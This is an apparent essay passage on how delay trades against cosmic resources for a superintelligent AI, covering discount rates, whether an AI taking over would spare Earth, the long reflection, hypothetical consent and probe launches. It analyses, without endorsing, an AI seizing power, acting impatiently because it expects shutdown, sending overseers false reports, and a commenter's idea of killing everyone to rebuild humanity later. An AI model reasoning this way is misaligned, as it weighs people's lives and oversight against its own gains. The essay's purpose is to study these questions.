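At a discount rate of 1% a year, the AI loses about 55 million times as much value from a year's delay itself as it does from galaxies receding out of reach during that year. At the same rate, a century of deliberation loses most of the value of the future.

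The two kinds of loss are equal when the discount rate r is about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year. At that rate, a good would take nearly 4 billion years to lose half its value. Ordinary discount rates are much higher, so anyone who uses one can ignore the expansion of the universe when calculating the loss from a delay.

Some reasons for discounting require only a rate far below this threshold. If the future is infinite, for instance, adding up its value without discounting may give no definite total. Bostrom mentions in a note that utilitarians might have to compromise on discounting if their actions could affect infinitely many people. But the economist Partha Dasgupta points out that any positive rate would be enough, and Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ per cent a year, which is too low to affect the comparison here.

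### How far a discounting AI can usefully reach

An AI that expands at a steady speed reaches more distant stars later, so discounting by time also discounts by distance. If the discount rate is 1% a year and the AI expands at nearly the speed of light, a star counts for about 1% less with each extra light year. That is about 10⁻¹⁶ per cent per yard, a kind of discount Parfit considered absurd.

Let n be the number of stars per cubic light year and v the speed of expansion as a fraction of light speed. After t years, the AI has settled this many stars:

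n × 4π(vt)³ ÷ 3

Multiplying this by exp(−rt) and adding it up over all future time gives 8π × n × v³ ÷ r⁴. On the same scale, one star that the AI uses from the first day onwards is worth 1 ÷ r. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the discounted reach, which is the number of stars in use from the first day that would be worth as much as the whole expansion:

discounted reach = 8π × n × (v ÷ r)³

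There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun. At 1% a year and nearly light speed, the discounted reach is:

8π × 0.004 × 100³ ≈ 100,000 stars

Without discounting, the AI could reach at least 10²¹ stars. With stars averaging 10³⁰ kg, Earth's share of the mass that counts is now:

6 × 10²⁴ kg ÷ (100,000 × 10³⁰ kg) = 6 × 10⁻¹¹

Dividing by the 1% that a year's delay loses gives Earth's delay equivalent:

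6 × 10⁻¹¹ ÷ (0.01 per year) = 6 × 10⁻⁹ years ≈ 0.2 seconds

An AI that discounts at 1% can therefore delay about a hundred million times longer than one that doesn't discount before it loses as much as it would by sparing Earth, but that is still not long enough for a conversation. It loses more by asking people anything than by leaving Earth's matter alone.

The results change more for larger set-asides. By mass, sparing the Sun would lose the AI as much as a 17-hour wait, up from less than a millisecond. Setting aside a fixed 0.01% for people would lose as much as a wait of less than four days, down from half a million years. Giving up the Milky Way, which Bostrom thought a slight sacrifice, would lose practically everything, more than waiting a thousand years would. This is because the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so anything there would count for only exp(−25,000)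 as much as the same thing here.

Bostrom says his conclusion could survive some discounting, and he is right about the size of the loss. By his figures, 100,000 stars could support 10³⁰ simulated people at a time, so each second of delay would lose 3 × 10²⁰ century-long lives. That is a hundred million times fewer than he calculated, but still an enormous number. His ranking of safety over speed is less secure. At a discount rate of 1% a year, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth about one year of delay rather than ten million.

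Beard and Kaczmarek expect time preference to make preventing extinction more important relative to enlarging the future. That is plausible when the choice is between a good distant future and a slightly better one. But discounting makes delay worse relative to extinction, so it can also be a reason to take risks to start sooner.

An AI might be unsure which rate is correct. As Greaves explains, the economist Martin Weitzman argued for averaging the discount factors that the possible rates imply, instead of the rates themselves. Over long periods, the lowest rate then dominates. Suppose the AI is nearly certain that it should discount at 1%, but sees a one in a trillion chance that it shouldn't discount at all. The two possibilities contribute:

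10²¹ stars × 50 billion years ÷ 10¹² = 5 × 10¹⁹ star-years, from not discounting

100,000 stars × 100 years = 10⁷ star-years, from discounting at 1%

The possibility of not discounting provides nearly all the expected value, so the loss from a year's delay falls back to about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. Averaging over these possibilities makes sense if the AI is unsure how risky the future is. It is harder to accept if the uncertainty is moral, because a view that the AI almost certainly rejects would then determine the result.

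### When Earth is half of what counts

Earth's share grows as the AI's discounted reach shrinks. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the reach falls to about 100 stars and Earth's delay equivalent rises to about 20 seconds. As long as the reach includes many stars, Earth's delay equivalent is proportional to the square of the discount rate divided by the cube of the speed.

A high discount rate alone does not make Earth important, because the Sun has over 300,000 times Earth's mass. If r is 100% a year, a good a year from now counts for 37% as much in this formula as one today. Even if the AI could travel at light speed, a planet orbiting the nearest star would count for only about 1.5% as much as one here, so the AI would care about little beyond the solar system. But if it could use the Sun's matter from the start, Earth's delay equivalent would be about a minute and a half.

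Earth matters much more if the AI is short of rock and can't use the Sun's hydrogen and helium instead. Earth has half the combined mass of the four inner planets. The last column below assumes that the AI can't use the giant planets or their moons, and that every other star has as much usable rock as the four inner planets.

| Yearly rate | Discounted reach at light speed | Earth's delay equivalent, by total mass | Earth's delay equivalent, by rock |
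|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 stars | 0.2 seconds | 4 hours |
| 10% | 100 stars | 20 seconds | 18 days |
| 100% | Little beyond the Sun | 1.5 minutes | 8 months |

Measuring matter by rock can reverse the ranking, so that delay loses the AI less than giving up Earth. This would be true of a two-week consultation at a discount rate of 10% a year, and even of half a year of debate at 100%.

The discount rate can be lower if the probes are slow. At 1% a year and a tenth of light speed, discounted reach is again about 100 stars, but each year of waiting loses only 1%. Earth's delay equivalent would then be about three minutes by total mass and six months by rock.

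Rock may not be scarce, though. *Eternity in six hours* estimates that half of Mercury would be enough to build collectors all around the Sun. If sunlight were the AI's limit, sparing Earth would deprive it of only the share that falls on Earth, about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Even at a discount rate of 100% a year, that loss equals only 14 milliseconds of waiting. The ranking would reverse only if the AI had a short discounted reach and needed Earth's rock for something that sunlight and the Sun's gas can't replace.

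At still higher rates, the time it takes to reach other planets starts to matter. If an AI discounts at 1% a day and needs a year to start industry anywhere else, rock on other planets counts for less than 3% as much as rock on Earth, so Earth makes up about 97% of the value of everything it could use. Giving up Earth would then lose as much as waiting just over a year, because the AI would have to wait about that long for anything else.

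The formula for discounted reach makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats each star as fully productive as soon as a probe arrives. It also assumes the same density of stars everywhere, although they thin out above and below the disc of the Milky Way, so the formula overstates the reach at discount rates well below 1%. Most importantly, it assumes that the AI can launch its probes immediately. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a start-up phase of 31 years would reduce the value of all other stars by 95%, from 100 stars to fewer than five. If the AI could use nearby rock in the meantime, Earth's delay equivalent by rock would rise from 18 days to almost a year.

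### Why an impatient AI might not spare Earth

Keeping Earth habitable may also slow the AI's early industry, and the AI loses more from that delay if it discounts the future. If the start-up phase takes three years longer, an AI that discounts at 1% a year loses 3% of the value, and one that discounts at 10% loses 26%. An AI that doesn't discount loses about half a billionth.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt treats an AI as impatient if it would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay, which means a discount rate well above 0.0012% a year. Most discount rates that people defend are higher. Even an AI with the median philosopher's time preference would lose about 60 parts in a million each month.

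An AI could also behave impatiently without caring about time itself. It might expect people to shut it down or replace it, or it might want something that is only worth having soon. An absolute rule against harming people would still bind it. But if it spared people only because it lost very little by doing so, impatience could change its decision.

One commenter doubted that slight concern would lead an AI to give up even a tiny fraction of its resources, because a billionth of the reachable universe is still a vast amount. Greenblatt replied that he meant a concern strong enough to make it give up a billionth or a trillionth however rich it was. With a limit of one billionth, the AI could afford this much delay:

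10⁻⁹ ÷ (1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year) ≈ 5.5 years without discounting

10⁻⁹ ÷ (0.01 per year) = 10⁻⁷ years ≈ 3 seconds at 1% a year

A patient AI could therefore accept a three-year delay to keep Earth habitable. At a discount rate of 1% a year, it could still leave Earth's matter alone, since the fraction lost is only 6 × 10⁻¹¹ measured by total mass, but it could not slow its industry for people's sake. At 10%, even sparing Earth's matter would exceed the AI's limit on losses.

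Impatience also makes an AI less likely to seize power, as Greenblatt notes. If taking control would require ten years, an AI that discounts at 10% a year would value it at only 37% of what immediate control would be worth. It would have more reason to accept a deal with people that gave it some of what it wanted straight away.

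## What the waiting buys

The delay costs worked out so far are gross figures. They count what an AI loses by starting late but leave out whatever people gain from the extra time. To net the two off, split the value the AI can expect into three factors:

expected value = chance of success × galaxies reached × value per galaxy

Success means that the AI does settle space and that nothing ruins the result, such as human extinction or a permanent tyranny. Delay reduces the number of galaxies by about one part in 5 billion a year, to use Ord's rounded figure. It is worth it if it raises the chance of success, or the value achieved in each galaxy, by a larger proportion. A delay of T years therefore breaks even at:

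gain needed = T ÷ 5 billion

| Delay | Gain needed | If the chance of success was 50%, it must rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 50.00000001% |
| 10,000 years | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50.0001% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 50.01% |

Nobody could estimate the chance of success anywhere near this precisely. So for any wait that people are likely to ask for, the lost galaxies hardly matter, and the decision depends on whether waiting makes the future better or worse. If it makes the future worse, the damage can easily be much larger than the loss of galaxies. If a 10,000-year wait lowered the chance of success from 50% to 49%, that drop would lose 10,000 times as much value as the galaxies that slipped out of reach.

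The rule assumes that settling the universe would be good. *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), a book whose author posts on the EA Forum as Caleb, argues that nobody should begin irreversible colonisation, such as with self-copying probes, until someone has demonstrated robust safeguards against suffering. If settling space would do more harm than good, each year of delay would be a benefit.

### Why one percentage point is worth millions of years

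An existential risk is a risk of extinction, or of some other disaster that permanently and drastically reduces what humanity could achieve. Bostrom claims that reducing this risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years, because galaxies last so long. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the galaxies' resources ran down evenly over a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would waste 1% of them. A one percentage point risk of losing everything has the same expected loss. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so the same delay would waste less than 1%, and a longer one would be worth accepting.

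With Ord's rate, the same trade comes to:

1% × 5 billion years = 50 million years

Galaxies become unreachable faster than stars burn out. If a late start wasted only starlight, the answer would be closer to 500 million years.

The figure of 50 million years applies only if success was almost certain to begin with. If the chance of success is 50%, raising it to 51% is a relative gain of 2%, which is worth a delay of about 100 million years. Raising it from 10% to 11% is worth about 500 million. The lower the initial chance of success, the longer an AI should be willing to wait for the same one-point improvement.

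But this is only the rate at which delay trades against risk. Somebody still has to show that waiting would lower the risk, and it wouldn't if people did nothing about the risk in the meantime.

### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for using the time well comes from Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill. They suggest that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should hold a "long reflection" before it settles space or does anything else it can't undo. According to *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the Global Priorities Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, described this as a period in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value.

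In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson quotes proposed lengths for the long reflection ranging from centuries to perhaps a million years. Waiting a few centuries would lose less than one part in 10 million of the reachable galaxies. In an interview that Felix Stocker quotes in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, a time he called "absolutely nothing" next to the billions of years that might follow. A delay of that length would lose about 30,000 galaxies.

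The main argument for reflecting is that people have often been confident and wrong. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay by a writer who works with Forethought, points out that if people had reached the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. Sixty years ago they would have taken segregation, and today we might take factory farming. *The most important thing we'll ever do*, a post on the EA Forum, concludes that we shouldn't trust whoever gets to space first to build a utopia there.

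Some mistakes about ethics could lose nearly all of the future's value. On one theory of population ethics, the value of a future is the total welfare of everyone in it, so the best use of a galaxy might be to fill it with huge numbers of barely happy minds. On another, a life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold and subtracts value if it is below, so if barely happy minds fall below the threshold, a galaxy full of them would be worse than an empty one.

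Very little confidence in reflection is enough to justify a long wait on these grounds. Suppose reflection has only a 1% chance of preventing a mistake that would halve the value of every galaxy. The expected gain is about 0.5%, which is worth a wait of 25 million years.

*For A Deep Reflection* argues that anyone who doubts that more thinking leads to better decisions should want less of it, since it would be a coincidence if we already did exactly the right amount. That may hold for thinking a little longer, but a worldwide moratorium lasting centuries would change much more than how much people think. *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggests that lack of time may not be our main problem. If people are unsafe overseers of powerful AI because of how they think, giving them longer to think in the same way won't make them safer.

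MacAskill has since made the idea more general. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he argues that society should aim for an intermediate state that puts it on course for a near-best future, without having to know yet what that future is. Such a state might include material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, debate in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. The long reflection is one version of this, and MacAskill says there may be others. An AI could therefore judge a wait by the condition it leaves people in as well as by its length.

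Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, worry about how MacAskill defines his goal of viatopia, which is a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best outcome. Suppose that a small group of well-meaning people could seize power with a 20% chance of reaching that standard, while democratic societies with market economies would certainly reach 45% of the best outcome. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation, but it is the only option with any chance of a viatopia. An AI that compares expected values, as the break-even rule does, would reject the coup.

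### What could go wrong during a long wait

Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a free society could avoid major change for long enough. An economy growing 3% a year becomes more than 360 times larger in 200 years. They argue that a 200-year reflection meant to prepare for radical change would first have to prevent that much growth, perhaps by banning AI development and space colonisation.

This is less of a problem if people only ask the AI to hold back its interstellar probes. By Forethought's estimate of physical limits, energy use could double about 42 times before it outgrew the solar system. If energy use grew in step with the economy, 3% growth could continue for almost a thousand years without anybody leaving for another star. A wait of 10,000 years would still require growth to slow or stop.

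Hanson accepts that people might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, but he objects to preventing practically all irreversible change for centuries. Many small, separate choices add up within a few decades to changes that would take enormous resources to reverse. Preventing all of these would take much stronger coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and he thinks it would amount to world government. He also argues that reversibility depends on how many resources people will spend, and that with no limit on spending, hardly anything except extinction is irreversible. This weakens the reply that only changes that are impossible to reverse need to wait. An intergalactic launch is one of the clearer cases of irreversible change, because nobody can recall a probe that has too long a head start.

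Stocker objects that humanity might have to make some of the decisions the reflection is supposed to examine before it can reflect on them. The reflection is supposed to begin after humanity has removed the main threats to its survival, but removing the threat of nuclear war might take a global government, and thinking well enough to answer the big questions might take enhanced human brains. Stocker also expects groups to race to break the agreement, because the first to leave may gain a great deal. The more likely they think the agreement is to collapse, the less reason they have to keep it. He concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold it together.

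Whoever runs those institutions might never end the wait. Hanson expects people to get used to a static world of debate and come to regard it as ideal, so the regime might last forever if a small group could veto its end. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes two ways a pause in AI development could become permanent. People might keep putting off the launch, like a swimmer who never feels like getting into cold water today. Or the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and by then others like them would have taken over. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about cases where one actor controls the timing.

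If a 10,000-year reflection has a 1% chance of never ending, the expected loss from that chance is 5,000 times the loss from the galaxies that become unreachable in the meantime.

Goldstein and Salib are less worried about such a permanent regime. They point out that a well-known argument that lock-in could happen, meaning the permanent entrenchment of one set of values, assumes an institution that nobody can challenge militarily or economically. No such institution has ever existed, and democracies have elections, separate branches of government and individual rights partly to stop one from forming. This is reassuring if power stays divided. But a worldwide ban on leaving the solar system would need an institution strong enough to stop every unauthorised launch. If only one superintelligent AI exists, it may already be the unchallengeable institution that Goldstein and Salib think unlikely.

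Values could also drift while people wait. People answering after 10,000 years would be about as distant from us as we are from early farmers. Some change would be welcome, since the purpose of the reflection is to find out where we are wrong. Goldstein and Salib expect open debate to produce moral progress, as long as ideas spread because they are true and not merely because they are catchy. But an AI might find it hard to tell whether people had reasoned their way to a new view or had just grown used to it. Advanced technology could also keep values from changing enough. If people lived indefinitely, or could design what their successors want, the reflection might end with the opinions it started with.

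There may also be no single answer to find. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some genuine values conflict and that no society can honour them all. In that case, reflection could still rule out some terrible futures, but people might debate for 10,000 years and end up with several incompatible good ones.

A catastrophe could end the wait before people reach any answer. Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If every century carried that risk, the chance of a catastrophe over the next thousand years would be 84%, according to *The Time of Perils* (2025). One in six per century is about 0.18% a year, some 9 million times the share of galaxies lost each year. The risk would have to fall to about one in 50 million per century to equal the share of galaxies lost in that time.

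Ord's proposal allows for this, because he would start the reflection only after humanity has made itself safe. His estimate also includes the danger from AI, much of which would be gone if a trustworthy superintelligent AI already existed. The only disasters that count against waiting are those that distant settlements would have survived. A commenter under *For A Deep Reflection* concludes more cautiously that people should reflect while they expand, and not let reflection delay expansion much.

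### What waiting costs people now alive

So far, the benefits of a settled universe have counted equally, regardless of who receives them. On a person-affecting view, which excludes people who would otherwise never exist, it matters a great deal whether people alive today survive long enough to benefit.

In 2003, Bostrom considered what people now alive would lose if humanity went extinct. If none of them will live to see space settled, each would lose about 40 years of life on average. That would be a terrible loss, but he thought it comparable in scale to poverty or disease, so preventing it would not automatically come before everything else. However, he thought nobody could be confident that medicine will advance too slowly for anyone alive today to live that long. Even a 1% chance of living for billions of subjective years could be worth an enormous amount to them. On this view, speed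 matters as well as safety, because somebody who dies of old age before the benefits arrive loses as much as somebody who dies in a catastrophe.

His 2026 paper puts numbers on this choice. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that with superintelligence they could have the yearly death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everybody at once, it still raises life expectancy as long as:

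(1 − x) × 1,400 years > 40 years

This holds for any x below 97%, but it does not follow that people should accept such a risk. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, and it treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40 years. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately.

Once it is possible to launch later, the deaths during each extra year have to be weighed against the danger that year removes. If people have an average of 40 years left, 2.5% of them die each year. To make up for those deaths, the chance of success has to rise by slightly less than that, about 2.4%, because people still live through part or all of the year spent waiting. This gain is 120 million times the one needed to make up for a year's lost galaxies. In reality, the required gain would be lower at first,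 because only about 0.8% of people now die each year, but it would rise as today's population aged.

To see how much this matters, suppose that starting at once has a 20% chance of ending in a catastrophe that kills everybody, and that each year of waiting removes a fixed proportion of the remaining danger. Another year is worthwhile as long as:

k × P ÷ (1 − P) > yearly loss

P is the danger that remains and k is the rate at which it shrinks, which is 0.69 a year if the danger halves every year. The table shows when waiting stops being worthwhile for three yearly losses: 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ from receding galaxies, 0.18% if Ord's risk of catastrophe continues during the wait, and 2.4% for people now alive.

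| How fast the danger shrinks | Best wait, counting only lost galaxies | Best wait, with Ord's risk of catastrophe | Best wait for people now alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| By half each year | 29 years | 6 years | 2.6 years |
| By 10% each year | 175 years | 23 years | 8 months |
| By 1% each year | 1,600 years | 26 years | None |

Bostrom's own models are more elaborate, but most of them also recommend short delays for people now alive. Long waits make sense only if the danger starts out very high and shrinks at a moderate pace. If it shrinks quickly, a short wait removes most of it, and if it hardly shrinks, people gain little by waiting. He expects time to be most useful just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when researchers can test the system itself. A pause of months or a few years at that point is often best.

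The right delay also differs from person to person. People who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while young and comfortable people are better able to wait. Bostrom thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should probably favour an earlier date.

In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he adds that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it could form one part of a more plausible view. One commenter objected that ordinary people care about more than their own survival, including what happens to their children and the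 world. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives in the paper, but expects it to roughly cancel out, because the young also care about parents and grandparents who can't wait.

These deaths, though, come from delaying superintelligent medicine, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, not from delaying the settlement of other galaxies. If the superintelligent AI already exists, and people allow it to treat them while its probes stay at home, most of the deaths in Bostrom's calculation don't result from the wait. But if people must approve everything the AI does, including its medicine, every day of debate could lead to as many as 170,000 deaths.

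An AI that gave people medical treatment in the meantime could also give them much of what they would want from space. If each tenfold increase in power benefits them by the same amount, the Sun alone provides 40% of the possible benefit, and they could start using its energy without waiting for the galaxies. At Bostrom's death rate for healthy 20-year-olds, about 7% of them would die during a century of deliberation. But 99.9% of the people who agreed to a 10,000-year reflection would die before it ended.

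## Ways to honour wishes with less delay

### Asking people or predicting their answer

The fastest way to learn humanity's wishes might be to model every living person instead of asking them. An AI that could do this might work out humanity's extrapolated will in a day of computing. The delay would lose it only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ of what it could have had, but nobody would have agreed to the result.

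Hypothetical consent is consent that people would have given but haven't. The classic objection to relying on it comes from Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973), a criticism of John Rawls. Rawls defended his principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all".

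Dworkin imagines a poker game in which the players discover, in the middle of a hand, that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, and tells the player who is winning that he would have agreed to this before the game. Dworkin thinks that if throwing the hand in is fair, that is the reason to do it, and the hypothetical agreement adds nothing. In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court can't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

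Using humanity's extrapolated will avoids the problem in the painting example but not the one in the poker game. It avoids the first because extrapolation adds the kind of knowledge the painting's owner lacked. If there are good reasons for settling the universe, the AI can explain them to people and see whether they agree.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, partly defends hypothetical consent. Two unconscious patients need blood transfusions. One would accept, while the other is a Christian Scientist who would refuse. Neither has said anything, and both would benefit equally, yet the doctor seems to have more reason not to treat the second. So what people would say matters. The doctor also doesn't need to know why the first patient would accept, whether from fear of death or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. Enoch uses this point to answer the complaint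 that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the reasons behind it.

He explains the difference by separating two things that consent protects. These are living by your own deepest commitments, which he calls nonalienation, and having the last say, which he calls sovereignty. A good prediction can protect nonalienation but not sovereignty. If Enoch's daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health, she doesn't threaten his deepest commitments, but she overrides a decision that was his to make. He thinks politics is largely about sovereignty, which people would lack under a dictatorship even if it suited everyone's deepest commitments.

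Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that hypothetical consent can show which principles are justified but can't by itself give anyone the right to enforce them. If somebody weeds your garden unasked, the fact that you would have agreed to pay him $25 doesn't entitle him to demand it.

Neither defence lets the AI skip asking people what they want. It could still use predictions to choose a proposal, to drop plans that would violate people's deepest commitments, and to act for people who can't answer. Enoch also discusses stopping someone from stepping onto an unstable bridge when there is no time to find an interpreter. That is the best case for acting on a prediction, but it depends on there being no time to ask. An AI that can wait a year at a loss of one part in 5 billion has time to ask.

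The table compares the waits, assuming that a vote takes a year and that uploaded people, whose minds run on computers, think a thousand times faster than before.

| Method | Wait before launch | Share lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what people would want | 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| A vote with a deadline | 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Permission given during the start-up phase | None | 0 |
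| A century's debate among uploaded people, then a general vote | 1 year and 5 weeks | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A vote on launching, with the use of space left for later | 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A vote that gives refusers their own region | 1 year | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, plus the region |
| A century of ordinary debate | 100 years | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |

### A vote with a deadline

If the AI explains its plan for eleven months and everybody votes in the twelfth, about three galaxies become unreachable during that year. The people who lose the vote have had a say, which they wouldn't have had if the AI had only predicted their wishes, but they haven't consented. If 1% of humanity votes no, 80 million people haven't consented.

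If the AI sets a deadline, it must also decide how to interpret silence. Stark counts tacit consent, in which people's conduct shows that they agree, as a kind of actual consent. Silence could be tacit consent if people knew it would be taken as agreement and could easily have said no, but not if they never heard about the vote.

The default outcome of a missed deadline can also give people a reason to stall. Supporters gain by wasting time if the default is yes, and opponents gain if it is a permanent no. It is safer for the default to be "not yet", with another vote on a fixed date, because a permanent refusal would lose far more than any consultation would.

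A tight deadline gains little. Cutting a ten-year consultation to one year saves about 27 galaxies, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ of the total. The longer consultation is better if rushing adds more than about one in 600 million to the chance of a ruinous mistake.

The AI could publish a forecast of the result before the vote. A large error would mean either that the AI doesn't understand people or that voters didn't understand the plan. Asking a random sample of voters to describe what they voted for would help show which.

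### Permission in advance

The AI can't send probes to other galaxies on the day it is built. In Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years, and people could debate the launch during that time. If they decide before the probes are ready, consulting them causes no delay. But taking Mercury apart needs separate permission, because nobody can put it back together afterwards.

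Agreeing in advance is real consent. Stark gives the example of promising to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still being repaired. The situation may never arise, but the promise was actually made. Dworkin adds that an actual agreement can bind a person even if he misjudged his own interests when he made it.

Asking early is also dangerous, because if the owner of the painting really had sold it on Monday, he would have had a much weaker complaint on Tuesday. Like a buyer who already knows what the painting is worth, the AI may know things that people don't, so it has to tell them everything it knows that could change their answer. The permission should also expire if the AI hasn't used it by a certain date.

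People can limit what they permit in space. *How to make the future better* suggests "if… then" agreements, which might take effect only once an intelligence explosion has begun, or once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Separate rules could cover objects in orbit, resources elsewhere in the solar system, and everything beyond it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends starting work early on the law of property claims in space.

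But people may not take the question seriously if they are asked too soon. *How to make the future better* says this is already happening, presumably because the relevant parties think very rapid expansion into space is extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. A yes from voters who thought the question was science fiction wouldn't mean much.

Probes can carry the permission with them, which avoids the approval rule that would leave the AI only 1/27 of the reachable universe. The people most likely to feel wronged are those who changed their minds and those who were too young to vote. If the vote took place at the start of the 31 years, nobody under 31 at launch would have had a say, so the AI should ask again shortly before the probes leave. The permission should set limits that people can measure, such as the number of probes and their destinations, so that they can detect a breach. They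 would need their own instruments to check, because a dishonest AI could send them false reports.

### Deliberation by people who think faster

If uploaded people think a thousand times faster, they can fit a century of debate into about five weeks and 10,000 years of reflection into ten years.

Many people would decline to be uploaded. In the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one commenter says that a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin brother who split off later than usual than like himself. Another reply describes an even quicker option for a superintelligence that would give humanity few resources, which is to upload nobody and rebuild humanity later from genetic data and Internet archives. This would kill everyone now alive, as the reply admits, and they are the people whose wishes the AI is supposed to honour.

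Volunteers who debate at this speed can't easily include everybody else. While a neighbour sleeps on a question for eight hours, the volunteers live through eleven months. They could slow down whenever they need an answer, but then the debate would move only as fast as its slowest participants. It makes more sense for the volunteers to work out proposals and for everybody to vote on them, which adds the year for the vote back to the delay.

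Each person should still have only one vote, however many copies of them are running. Volunteers who have lived through 10,000 years of argument may also no longer resemble the people they speak for. The AI could run several groups that can't influence one another and compare their conclusions. If the conclusions depend mostly on who was in each group at the start, more debate is probably not bringing them closer to an answer. Agreement between the groups would be better evidence of progress, but not proof, because the AI runs the computers and could nudge every group in the same direction.

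### Launching before deciding

The AI could also send its probes straight away, with orders to secure each galaxy and leave it almost untouched until people decide what to do with it. It would then send the decision by radio or laser, and the signal would overtake the probes on the way.

If the probes travel at 99% of the speed of light, an order sent a century after them catches up 9,900 light years from Earth, still inside the Milky Way. After a 10,000-year debate, the order would catch up at 990,000 light years, well before the probes reached the Andromeda galaxy. People could deliberate for about 165 million years before the furthest galaxies within the probes' range moved too far away for an order to reach them. Launching first therefore avoids nearly all the loss from delaying for the debate, though the AI still has to wait for permission to launch.

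However, an order can arrive too early. A probe bound for a galaxy 5 billion light years away gets there about 50 million years later than light that left at the same time. A 30-gram probe could hardly carry a receiver that works over such distances, so it would have to build one on arrival. By then, an order sent a century after launch would already have passed it. Earth would have to keep repeating the message for at least 50 million years, or settlements along the way would have to store it and pass it on. A second wave of probes could carry the orders on board, but it would miss the same galaxies as a launch delayed until the orders were ready.

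The probes also need a rule for what to do if no order ever comes. If they stay dormant, a broken transmitter could make the AI lose everything it launched them for. But dormancy respects objectors better than going ahead with a standard plan, which anyone could trigger by silencing the transmitter.

The orders must also be hard to forge. Whoever controls the transmitter, or can imitate its signature, controls billions of galaxies, so launching first gives people a strong reason to seize power during the debate.

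Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes controlling settlements by putting a guardian AI on every probe. The guardian would stay more powerful than anything else in its colony. It would stop the colony from seizing other people's resources, causing suffering on an astronomical scale, or doing anything that might destroy the universe. It would also block any new probe without a copy of itself. Enforcement has to be local because news of a violation might take millions of years to reach neighbouring galaxies. The guardians would accept new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote.

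This would let people send decisions to probes already on their way, but Forethought says launches may still have to wait until people have reflected enough to choose the guardian's design and rules, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature. The rules would need to be flexible enough to allow moral progress, but not so easy to change that rogue actors could rewrite them. Identical guardians might all share one bug, but using more designs raises the chance that at least one is faulty. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme if nobody could guarantee that the guardians would enforce only a narrow code. Launching before deciding makes that harder to guarantee, because the probes must be ready to obey almost any later instruction.

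If the debate lasts a century, launching early saves one part in 55 million of the total. If it also raises the chance that the whole project goes wrong by more than that, the AI does better by waiting. It is hard to believe that anyone could be that sure a machine will still follow its orders billions of years later.

The AI could first run a trial by sending probes to a star ten light years away and checking whether they stay dormant, obey a real order and reject a forged one. The first results would be back in about 20 years. Postponing the main launch until then would lose 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, so the trial is worthwhile if it removes a risk of more than about one in 280 million. There may be no other chance to notice a fault in time, because about seven eighths of the galaxies in range are too far away for probes there ever to report back.

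Even if everything works, launching first overrules anyone who objects to settlement itself, and they may have serious reasons. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) treats settlement as an open question and asks whether the expected value of the future is positive at all. A stop order could still reach the probes, but it couldn't bring them back, and the objectors would have to rely on machines they never wanted to launch. The later debate would also change, because rejecting settlement would now mean giving up galaxies that people had already claimed. So the AI still has to ask before it launches, but it can ask a narrower question, which people may be able to answer sooner than they can agree on how the universe should be used.

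### A region for those who refuse

People who vote no could have a region of their own, where the AI builds nothing and they make the rules. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* points out that a superintelligence could adopt non-coercion as one of its aims, so weaker minds would still make their own decisions. Creating the region adds no delay if people vote on it together with the main plan.

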